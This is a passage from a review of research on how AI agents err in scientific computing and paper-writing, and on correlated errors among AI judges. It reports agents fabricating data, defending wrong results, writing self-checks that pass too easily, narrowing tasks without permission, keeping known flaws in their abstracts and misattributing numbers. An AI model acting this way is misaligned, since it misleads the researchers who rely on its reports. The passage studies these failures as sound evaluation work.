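With q = 0.999, an agent without voting has less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000 moves. With a lead of three votes, the error rate per move falls to about one in a billion, and the chance of completing all of the roughly one million moves is about 99.9%. A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four votes for the same chance of success.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and required a lead of three votes. They also discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. Discarding them mattered mostly for the few moves on which the model was unusually likely to err repeatedly. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but the finished solution had no errors.

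Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. Their result shows that errors don't have to compound, but only under demanding conditions. The strategy was given in advance, every step was tiny, agents could easily tell whether two answers agreed, and each handover passed on the complete state of the puzzle. Anchan and Sen calculate that, over a million steps, the loss at each handover has to be around one in a million or less, however good the voting is. A written summary of a research project probably loses much more than that.

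Voting also works only if the voters make different errors. If 1% of answers are wrong and all the voters share a tenth of those errors, about 0.1% of steps stay wrong no matter how many votes the system collects, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly is only 37%. This may partly explain why voting barely helped in the running-total experiments of Sinha and colleagues, where all the voters saw the same history. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER to a network of error-correcting checks, but its theory leaves out confidently wrong messages, which is what silent errors amount to.

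When the right answer is less common than a wrong one, voting lowers accuracy. With q = 0.4 and a lead of three, the vote is right only 23% of the time in the worst case. Park and colleagues found a more extreme example when they tested the agent that writes Paimon's simulation scripts. To measure how far the lithium ions travel, a script has to correct for the drift of the whole liquid. In 99 of 100 scripts, the agent chose an option that instead subtracts the average motion of the lithium ions. A vote among those scripts would almost certainly have chosen the wrong option.

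Better information raised the share of correct scripts from 1% to 66% when Park and colleagues had a stronger model mark the relevant passages in the software manual. Voting until one answer leads by three votes could then, in principle, raise the share to about 88%, if the remaining errors were independent.

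## Simulation code that runs but solves the wrong problem

The wrong drift correction in Paimon's scripts was a valid option in the software, so the software gave no error message. Programs that simulate heat, flow or stress have the same weakness, because they solve whatever equations the input file describes, even if the user meant different ones.

### What convergence shows

Such a program starts from a guess u and improves it until the equations almost balance. The remaining imbalance is the residual, R(u), and a run has converged once R(u) is close enough to zero. The program calculates R from the equations in its file, so a tiny residual is good evidence that u solves those equations but no evidence that they are the right ones.

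Consider a metal rod of length 1 and conductivity k, with an even heat source s along its length and both ends at temperature 0. The steady temperature u at position x satisfies

−k u″ = s, which gives u = s x(1 − x)/2k

The highest temperature is s/8k, in the middle. If the input file leaves out the condition at the right-hand end, MOOSE, a widely used open-source simulation program, treats that end as insulated. The solution becomes u = s(2x − x²)/2k, and the highest temperature is now s/2k, at the right-hand end, which is four times as high. Both runs converge and give a smooth curve.

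Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, give a two-dimensional example. A substance spreads through a rectangle with a round hole in it, and its concentration c follows

∂c/∂t − ∇·(D∇c) = s

Here D is how easily the substance spreads at each point, s is a source, and nothing passes through the edge of the hole. They made five versions of the input file, each with one mistake: letting the hole absorb the substance, omitting the source, using the same D everywhere, calculating the final steady state instead of the change over time, or starting from the wrong concentration. All five ran to completion and produced a believable picture of a different problem.

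### How often models make this mistake

To measure this, Song and colleagues built MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation requests in ordinary engineering language. The requests cover heat conduction, flow through porous rock, elasticity and other physics, and each has a reference input file written by an expert. Three models wrote a MOOSE input file for every request in a single attempt. Five models, including one of the first three, did the same but first wrote down the specification that each file was meant to follow.

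| Model | Wrote a specification first | Files that ran, of 220 | Ran but violated the reference | Ran and passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | No | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 132 | 75 (57%) | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Yes | 78 | 52 (67%) | 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 110 | 73 (66%) | 29 |
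| GPT-6 Sol | Yes | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The remaining files ran but contained something the checks could not settle. A file counted as having run if it started a calculation without an error, even if it did not finish. But the share with violations was almost the same, at 39% to 56%, among the first three models' files that ran to completion.

Nearly all the violations were in the physics. Of the 180 faulty files from the first three models, 104 had a wrong coefficient and 83 had a wrong boundary condition, even though the models were instructed to copy every stated value exactly. Newer models were not reliably better, although GPT-6.1 Terra did much better than the rest. The GPT models worked with reasoning switched off and could not revise their files, so an agent that can reason and test its work would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

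A violation may not matter if it barely changes the answer, so Song and colleagues solved the first three models' files for 98 of the requests and compared the results with the expert's. Many files failed or were not comparable. Among the comparable files, 63 had violations, and 56 of those were off by more than 1%. Their median error was 193%, close to the 200% error of giving the right answer with the wrong sign. Of the 48 comparable files that passed every check, only 6 were off by more than 1%.

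Two of those six were off by about 100% even though they used the same equations as the reference. The mesh, the grid of small cells the program calculates on, was too coarse to show a thin layer where a chemical reaction takes place. The expert's mesh was also too coarse, so the reference answers for these two were unreliable too.

### Reading the equations back from the file

Song and colleagues could check so many files because a MOOSE file lists its equations term by term. Each entry adds one known piece to the residual:

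R(u) = (sum of the terms inside the material) + (sum of the terms at its boundaries)

An entry named HeatConduction, for example, adds the term for heat flow. The verifier, an ordinary program that uses no language model, looks up each entry in a table to reconstruct the equations, coefficients, boundary conditions and starting values. It compares these one by one with the reference and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It doesn't run the simulation, and it never accepts a file with an entry it can't interpret.

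The same equations can be written in many ways, so a verifier needs to check the physics in a file, not its wording. Song and colleagues tested the verifier on altered versions of the expert files. Its verdict never changed across 962 rewrites that preserved the physics, such as renaming a variable or splitting one term into two halves. A simple comparison of entries would have wrongly flagged 742 of them. They also made 1,313 changes to the physics, such as doubling a coefficient or deleting a term. The verifier flagged 1,286 of these as violations and accepted none of the other 27. When they solved a sample in MOOSE, all 77 rewrites gave the same answer as the original files, and 75 of 80 comparable changes to the physics gave a different one.

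The verifier makes mistakes. For example, it wrongly flagged a file that modeled a stretched elastic bar as a mathematically equivalent diffusion problem. It also inherits any error in the reference, and the team had to correct 38 terms in 34 of the expert files. The method could work for other simulation languages in which the equations are written out, but not for software that hides them behind a single command.

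### When the specification is wrong

In real use there is no expert file to compare with, so Song and colleagues tested whether the model's own reading of the request is a good enough substitute. Seven models each wrote a specification and an input file, then had one chance to repair the file. For the repair, they received either an instruction to check their own work, the log from running the file, or the verifier's report on how the file differed from their specification.

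The researchers scored the repaired files against the expert references. The verifier's report led to better repairs than self-checking for GPT-6 Sol and Qwen3-32B, but worse repairs for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-6 Luna. For the other two models, the difference was too small to be sure of.

Suppose a user asks for a conductivity of 30, and the model puts 30 in the file but writes 3 in its specification. The verifier correctly reports the mismatch, and the model changes the file to 3. Something like this happened in 28 of the 35 cases where the verifier's report made GPT-5.4 mini's file worse, and in 30 of the 54 such cases for GPT-5.4. Self-checking with the same specifications caused this only twice across both models. Running the files would not have exposed the damage, since slightly more of GPT-5.4's files ran after repair with the report than after self-checking.

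To confirm the cause, the researchers corrected the specifications step by step. On a scale where 1 means every check was satisfied, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.778 to 0.864 with the verifier's report and from 0.815 to 0.826 with self-checking. With good specifications, all three models whose scores the verifier had lowered did better with the verifier than with self-checking.

A mostly correct specification isn't enough, though. GPT-5.4 wrote the most accurate specifications of the seven models but was still among those the report harmed most. A mismatch shows that either the file or the specification is wrong, but not which one. In the invented example, an agent that checked the request again or asked the user would have kept the 30.

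### Agents that test their own code

Models do much better when given a precise specification. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 17 programming tasks with detailed descriptions of the required calculation. The best model wrote correct code in 87.1% of single attempts. The tasks and most of the settings differed from those in MooseBench, so the specification can't explain the whole gap.

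Letting models run and revise their code helped in some cases and hurt in others. With one set of tools, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of writing at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of writing three correct ones. The second figure matters more to a user who can't tell which programs are correct.

Hamdi and colleagues also examined 249 runs in which agents submitted wrong code. In 73% of these runs the agents' tests left out important cases, and in 70% the agents relied on generic consistency checks that wrong code can pass. In 28.5% the tests contained the same error as the code. In an exploratory version, one agent wrote the code and another tested it, which raised the chance of three correct programs to 88.8%.

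Models can also check code they did not write for wrong physics. For *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) took 32 textbook solvers and made a faulty version of each that still ran. Gemini 3.7 Flash judged 93% of the programs correctly by reading them, and running them added only about two percentage points. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash found none of the actual defects in 31% of the faulty programs it correctly rejected, so its explanations would have been little help in repairing them. Many of the defects in the study made the results grow without limit or oscillate, which is easier to notice than a plausible result for the wrong problem.

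### A confident defence of wrong physics

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a researcher with no training in fluid mechanics who used GPT and Claude models to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, on copper in a hot tube of methane and other gases. When the researcher asked for the whole simulation at once, every attempt failed to converge. Building it in six stages worked, but it also produced "false summits", the paper's term for simulations that converge and look right but contain wrong physics.

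One concerned how the moving gas carries methane. The correct term is ∇·(ρuY), where ρ is the density of the gas, u its velocity and Y the share of methane in it. Without guidance from the literature, both assistants first used ∇·(uY). By the product rule,

∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y∇·u

The last term is zero in a gas of constant density. Here the gas warms by 970 degrees and expands about fourfold, which makes ∇·u roughly 100 per second, so the term removes methane that no reaction has used. In one version, methane dipped slightly around the copper, exactly where a real reaction would lower it. In another, where diffusion did most of the transport, methane fell to 27% of its inlet level. Running the simulation with all reactions switched off exposes the error, because the methane level should then be the same at both ends of the tube.

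The simulation also appeared finished when it was still wrong about how fast graphene covers the copper. The growth rate should include a factor of (1 − θ), where θ is the covered fraction, because new carbon can settle only on bare copper. Claude's first version left this factor out. Later revisions had faulty units and an ineffective boundary, and then an inverted density formula that made graphene cover 98.5% of the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast. The simulation still converged and conserved mass almost perfectly.

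Each time, Claude defended the result by citing a low Damköhler number, the ratio of the reaction's speed to the speed at which the gas supplies methane. When asked further about the fast growth, it gave more elaborate versions of the same argument. A low Damköhler number can explain why the methane level barely changes, but not why the copper filled up in half a second. Dividing the amount of carbon in a full layer by the published deposition rate would have given a time of hundreds of seconds. The researcher found the errors by auditing the equations manually.

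The paper uses the term "silent drift" for a wrong value that passes unnoticed from stage to stage. GPT set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The check at that stage tested the shape of the flow but not its absolute speed, so the error remained through 13 more prompts. One line of arithmetic is enough to find it. The gas supply was 100.5 cubic centimetres a minute at standard conditions, which expands to about 1,750 cubic centimetres a second at the reactor's low pressure and room temperature. Dividing that by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives about 3.45 metres per second.

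Giving the assistants explicit rules from the literature cut the prompts needed for the last stage from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. The rules did not eliminate either kind of error, and the defence of the 200-fold error happened while they were in place. This is one researcher's experience with one simulation, so it can't show how common such defences are.

### Agents that accept empty output

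Some agents overlook even obvious signs of failure. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 physics papers by writing the code from scratch. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the methods but 21% for the accuracy of its data, and 34% overall. No agent fully reproduced any paper.

In one task, Codex wrote scripts that ran without an error message but produced no output. In another, a missing shift before a Fourier transform moved a laser pulse out of the time window, leaving values of almost zero. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced such anomalies to their cause. The agents usually accepted the output, and in several tasks they fabricated data instead. A person would notice an empty file at once, but in an unattended pipeline the error goes unnoticed unless the agent reacts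 to it. The study dates from March 2026, and newer models may well catch more of these errors.

### Letting ordinary code build and check the input

One response is to keep the language model from writing the equations. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (Upadhyay and Reinhart, 2026) describes a system in which the model fills in a form with the materials, loads and type of problem. Ordinary code then passes the form to one of five human-written simulation templates. The model writes code only for unusual shapes. The templates came within 1% of known answers on smooth problems and within 2–5% on harder ones, but every new kind of physics needs a new template.

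The model produced a valid form on the first attempt for 9 of 15 test requests, and for all 15 after retries, with 97.1% of the fields correct. At that rate, if mistakes were independent, a form with 20 fields would be entirely correct only about 55% of the time. The system rejects impossible values, such as a negative stiffness, but a plausible wrong value can pass unnoticed.

Another approach lets the model write the input file, then checks and repairs it. *MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5.2's share of runnable MOOSE files from 5% to 89.5% this way. In a smaller test on ten problems with known answers, a language model judged that all ten files matched the request, but only eight gave accurate numbers.

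Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, measured how different kinds of help affect a language model's ability to set up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. Their system accepts a result only if the simulation finishes, passes physical checks and matches the request. With no help, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote files in a valid format in 5 of 20 attempts, and the system accepted none of the results. Documentation and examples made all 20 files valid, but still none passed. Routines that repaired the structure of the files made no difference on their own. When other routines also calculated the starting pressures and well settings, the system accepted all 20. The team developed the routines using the same two test problems, so the success rate on unfamiliar problems could be much lower.

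Their work also shows why physical checks are not enough. One request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide a second for 1,460 days and then stop. The model wrote files that set the rate at 5 or 10 kilograms a second and never stopped the injection. They passed the mass-balance check because the carbon dioxide stored underground equaled the amount injected, so only a comparison with the request could reveal the error. In another test, the team gave the sealing rock above the reservoir the same permeability as the reservoir, and the results still passed every physical check.

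Repairs also need limits. During development, the model once rewrote a whole file to remove some warnings and deleted the instruction that drove the simulation, so the program exited without taking any time steps. The system now restricts repairs of existing files to small local edits and checks that the required parts of the file remain. In tests, it fixed each of three planted defects with one edit.

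When a request leaves something open, the routines either apply a default and record it or, if they detect the ambiguity, stop and request clarification. The record doesn't include values that the language model filled in itself, so a reader may not be able to tell the model's numbers from the user's.

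## Papers by AI agents that do not match the work behind them

An agent can make new mistakes when it writes up its results, usually the last step of a research pipeline. Its paper may describe an experiment the agent never ran, or give a real number from the wrong run. Someone who reads only the paper has no way of noticing either mistake.

### From a log file to a claim

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers and kept the records of each run. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 was working on a way to simulate waves in a plasma (an electrically charged gas) on a quantum computer. It first had to reproduce nine known frequencies, each to within 5%. Its script calculated the error in each frequency f as

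error = |f − f₀| / f_max

where f₀ is the correct value and f_max is the highest of the nine. To get a relative error, the script should have divided by f₀ instead. By its own measure the worst error was 1.73%, and the agent noted that this was well under 5%. But one frequency that should have been 0.250 came out as 0.234, which is 6.4% too low and fails the requirement.

The agent saved the 1.73% in a log and copied it into the file that supplies the paper's numbers. Before finishing, it ran what it called a traceability audit, which compared that file with the logs. They matched, and the agent reported that everything was verified. The audit could detect only copying errors, and the mistake was in the formula.

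### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

Lee and colleagues recruited ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields from quantum computing to materials science, and specified what a successful study would have to achieve. Nine agents each attempted every problem, given the original paper, its code and data, and all the success criteria. The agents had no time limit, and Lee's team restarted them for up to five rounds so they could review and improve their work.

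Each paper had to meet three conditions. Its claims had to match the code and logs (integrity), it had to include all the required files and records (completeness), and it had to meet the scientist's standard for a successful study (sufficiency). GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, graded every paper four times against a detailed checklist.

None of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three open-weight models, never passed it. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, so these rates may soon be out of date.

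The integrity checklist had about 18 items per paper, and a paper failed if it missed any one of them. GPT-6 Astra's papers satisfied 97.8% of the items. If failures were independent, about 68% of its papers would satisfy every item, which is close to the 73% that did. This strictness explains only part of the result. When Lee and colleagues required just 90% of the items, the number of passes rose from 21 to 31, but the six weaker agents still had none.

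Many of the failures on the other conditions were in record-keeping. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, came with everything the task required. Others lacked, for example, a dated plan from before the experiments or separate logs for repeated training runs. 83 papers also failed scientifically, missing the targets that the scientists had set.

To test the grading, the scientists read papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written them. The automatic grader matched all 41 of their judgements on whether a paper had achieved its goal. This supports the verdicts on scientific success, at least for those three agents, but it is a weaker test of the integrity verdicts, which depend on comparing a paper with its files.

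### Checks that pass too easily

Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs to find out what had gone wrong. In 58 of them, the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. For example, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four versions of a quantum algorithm at two settings each, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but gave it the launch program's list to check against, which omitted the four missing experiments. The second program reported 41 of 41 complete, and the agent kept trusting this result in later reviews.

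A check can also pass because it never ran. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly searched a finished paper for double question marks, which mark broken cross-references, and found none. It later discovered that the program it used to extract the text wasn't installed. With a different program, it found six. The agent noticed and fixed the problem, but a search also returns zero when there is no extracted text to search, so a count of zero doesn't establish that a document is clean.

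In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and went on anyway. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol was developing a new way to describe the surroundings of each atom in an interatomic potential. Its method beat the standard one when fitted to 80% of the data but lost when fitted to all of it. After many attempts to improve it, the method also missed its target for learning from less data and did worse on all three additional metals. The agent then based the paper on these results and checked only that its records were complete. Because it reported the shortfalls, this was an unfinished job rather than a silent error.

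The third behaviour, narrowing the task without permission, occurred in 21 runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 was simulating the damage that a fast-moving atom does inside a metal. These simulations switch between two interatomic potentials, one of them for very hot atoms, and the agent had to show that a new switching rule kept the simulations stable at higher energies than the old rule did. It cancelled a batch of 48 simulations as too slow and decided that it had time for only 25 to 30 in total, though the benchmark set no time limit. Later it cut the high-energy test to six simulations. They stayed stable under both rules, so the test couldn't show that either rule was better.

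The agent based its stability claim on a calculation of how each rule would treat the same hot atoms. This approximation gave a plausible explanation of why the new rule should be more stable, but the agent did not measure whether it was.

Narrowing a task can be reasonable. On another problem, the same model skipped two compute-heavy runs on the grounds that they had to give the same results as runs it had already done, which it had confirmed on two cases that needed less compute. This reasoning may well be right, but the scientist had asked for those runs, and the agent's final check counted them as complete without testing whether they had been done.

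More time doesn't seem to fix these habits. For a given agent, longer runs were on average no better or worse than shorter ones, though the slowest agents were among the weakest.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Most of these integrity failures were more ordinary than fraud. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, reviewed the grader's individual verdicts. Items checking whether the paper matched the code failed 52% of the time, and those checking whether its numbers could be traced failed 38% of the time. Items designed to catch open cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, failed about 1% of the time. In typical cases, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

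Alfaqeeh and colleagues then hand-checked a sample of 256 individual numbers from 18 of the papers. Of these, 211 were reported results and the rest were settings or extraction errors. The agent's files supported 158 of the results. Of the 53 unsupported ones, 47 appeared in the files as the result of a different run, metric or experiment, and six were missing. After correcting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated that 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

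One paper reported a single run's result as the average of three runs. Another reported a standard deviation, which measures how much results vary, as the error itself. In a third, the accuracy reported for the proposed method was actually that of the method it was meant to improve on.

The obvious automatic test is to search the files for each reported number, but this accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. An agent's files can contain thousands of results, so almost any number will match something. Suppose they hold 2,000 values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of them rounds to a particular three-decimal number is

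1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

This also casts some doubt on the four-in-five figure. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues added 7 to the last digit of the papers' numbers, making them certainly wrong, 88% still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something by chance, and an annotator could count it as misattributed. Some of the matches look too close for coincidence, such as the single run reported as an average. Others are probably coincidences, such as an overhead factor of 1.57 whose only match was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. So the agents may have invented more numbers than the six missing ones.

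### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the right source as well as the right value. It is an ordinary program that uses no language model. For each number in a paper, it collects the words around it, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same value and compares the words attached to that entry, such as its label and file name, with the words from the paper. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set attached to the entry, the score is

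s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that the claim and the entry share. The denominator lowers the score of entries with long, general descriptions, which share words with almost any claim. For example, if a nine-word claim and a four-word entry share three words, they contain ten different words in all and the score is 3/(√10 × √9), or about 0.32.

Next, the checker repeats the search with ten decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the number. For 0.4583, they range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the claim only if the original number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. Comparing against decoys guards against files with so many similar results that a wrong value would fit just as well.

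One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry labelled as half-chain entropy in bits, with a value of 0.87487 and a score of 0.38, so the checker certified the claim. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the claim. The human annotators agreed that the number came from the wrong source.

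The annotators found that 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified were traceable, a precision of 92%. The checker accepted only 1.3% of numbers that were wrong by construction. The tradeoff is that it certifies only about 23% of the reported results.

The annotators could trace 80 of the 126 results that the checker had left uncertified, so "not verified" usually did not mean "false". In some cases the right entry scored slightly too low, because sentences with several numbers also contain many unrelated words. In others, a log line with a vague label scored higher than the real source.

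Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence, recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Among numbers not used to tune either method, both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

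On 99 of the papers, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. GPT-6 Astra's figure is based on only four papers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 14%, even though the grader had rated its integrity almost as highly as Sol's. A possible reason for this difference is that the grader had only two or three items per paper about tracing numbers, so it mainly checked headline results.

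Certification also does not show whether the experiment was sound. The 1.73% error reported in the plasma paper came from the agent's own calculation, so even a perfect provenance check would have accepted it.

### A second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same checklist. Claude passed 12 of them on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The two models disagreed on 8 papers, of which Claude passed 7 and GPT-6 Astra passed 1.

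If the same pattern held for all 135 papers, about 50 would pass the integrity check instead of 21, and about 85 would fail instead of 114. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and included extra papers that had passed, but it suggests that "most papers fail" is a safer conclusion than the exact figure. Nobody has resolved the disputed verdicts by hand, so it isn't known which judge is more accurate.

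Part of the instability arises because a single failed item decides the verdict. When Lee and colleagues had each judge grade the same 52 papers four times, GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict every time for 87% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 for 69%. Both judges still ranked OpenAI's agents first, then Anthropic's, then the open-weight models.

### When the original researchers are the judges

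A checklist can establish whether a paper is honest and complete, but it is worse at judging the quality of the research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead used what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two strong papers on AI that were not yet public, gave an agent the central question of each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the result. The graders had already spent a long time on the question, and the agent couldn't look up the answer.

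The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers whose questions they were clearly rejected both papers. A second model with different software around it failed in the same ways. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may judge a different approach to their own question harshly. Still, the result matches Lee and colleagues' study, in which agents readily produced code, figures and a finished manuscript but fell short on the research itself.

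*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, reports that the agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to spend exploring ideas, how often to get feedback from AI review tools, and how long the paper could be. Skipping a required review removes one of the few chances to catch a silent error.

### Flaws that agents find and leave in

An agent can identify a critical flaw while reviewing its own work and still report the conclusion unchanged. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight combinations of model and software on 100 tasks based on published science, and sorted the failures in the 800 runs into 45 types. This failure was the most common, occurring in 82.5% of runs.

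In one run, the agent was asked to test whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load better than a neural network. It handled the data properly and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076, and the agent noted that more than 0.6 is typical. In the review section of its report, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and that the main finding was "uninterpretable". The abstract still opened with the 22.4% reduction in error. Retraining the network, or adding a trivial forecast as a second baseline, would have taken very little work.

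This flaw is silent only for some readers, such as people who read just the abstract and later agents that extract the headline result to use in their own work. Paimon's warnings about a poor fit, by contrast, came with the number they applied to, so the user could hardly miss them.

The study also suggests that mismatches are more common than invented results. In 72% of runs, the code differed from the method the report described. The better systems invented results much less often, in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 8% of failures.

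An AI judge did most of the sorting. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, the experts had found about 85% of the failures the judge reported. Fei and colleagues don't give the judge's accuracy for each type of failure, so the 82.5% could be fairly inaccurate. The systems also included small models such as GPT-5 mini, and none was as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

Fei and colleagues suggest that the software around an agent could block a report until the agent has dealt with every serious flaw it has written down, either by fixing the result or by changing the claim. They haven't tested this, and it can't help with a flaw the agent never noticed. To avoid misattributed numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values directly from clearly labelled result files instead of retyping them.

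The plasma paper already took its numbers from a file, and its agent had no recorded flaw to fix. To catch the error, a person or another program would have had to recalculate the percentages from the nine pairs of frequencies, which the script had printed beside the 1.73%.

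## Why several checkers can miss the same error

Adding more reviewers can help catch errors like the one in the plasma paper, but it helps less if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

### What independence is worth

Two checks are independent if knowing that one missed an error tells you nothing about whether the other missed it too. Take three reviewers who each miss 10% of errors. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss a given error is

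0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that half of the errors each reviewer misses are missed by all three, perhaps because they all learned the same wrong formula. Each reviewer misses 10% of errors, so about 5% get past everyone, fifty times as many as when the reviewers miss errors independently. Adding more reviewers who miss the same errors can't bring the figure below 5%. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each of them misses 10% in both cases.

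Statisticians often express this loss as an effective number of independent opinions. Let r be the correlation between two checkers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both checkers always err on the same items. Then n checkers are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula comes from averaging. When n scores are correlated, the variance of their average is 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be for independent scores, as if there were fewer of them. With 100 checkers and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 5. Even a million checkers would not take it past 1/r, which is exactly 5. The same arithmetic applies to studies that people combine into an overall safety assessment.

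The formula describes averages, so it can understate the risk that every reviewer misses the same error. In the example with the shared formula, r is about 0.47, which makes the three reviewers equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. At that number, about 3% of errors would get past every reviewer, but 5% actually do.

### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make errors independent by having several teams write the same safety-critical program without talking to each other. The system would then choose each output by a vote among the finished programs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs.

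Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Voting would still have helped a lot. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen programs would fail on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 in a million.

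Some of the programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs, such as three points almost in a straight line. Keeping the teams separate doesn't protect against the second kind of shared failure, because the difficulty comes from the problem they are all solving.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions that hundreds of models had already answered. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

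Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

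Errors in the answer key may explain some of this agreement. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

In the same study, one model acted as the judge, and its answers served as the answer key for the others. Wrong answers counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake, which inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models stronger than the judge scored too low because they lost marks wherever they were right and the judge was wrong.

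Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

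The majority vote of the nine judges was right for 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right for 71.8%. If the judges had kept the same individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. Giving the judges different instructions didn't remove the problem, and better ways of counting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

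Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two answers to a question and compared the picks with reference labels. The table gives their results for the same 400 pairs of answers. The open-weight models in the study, whose parameters anyone can download, are small and fairly old.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
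|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
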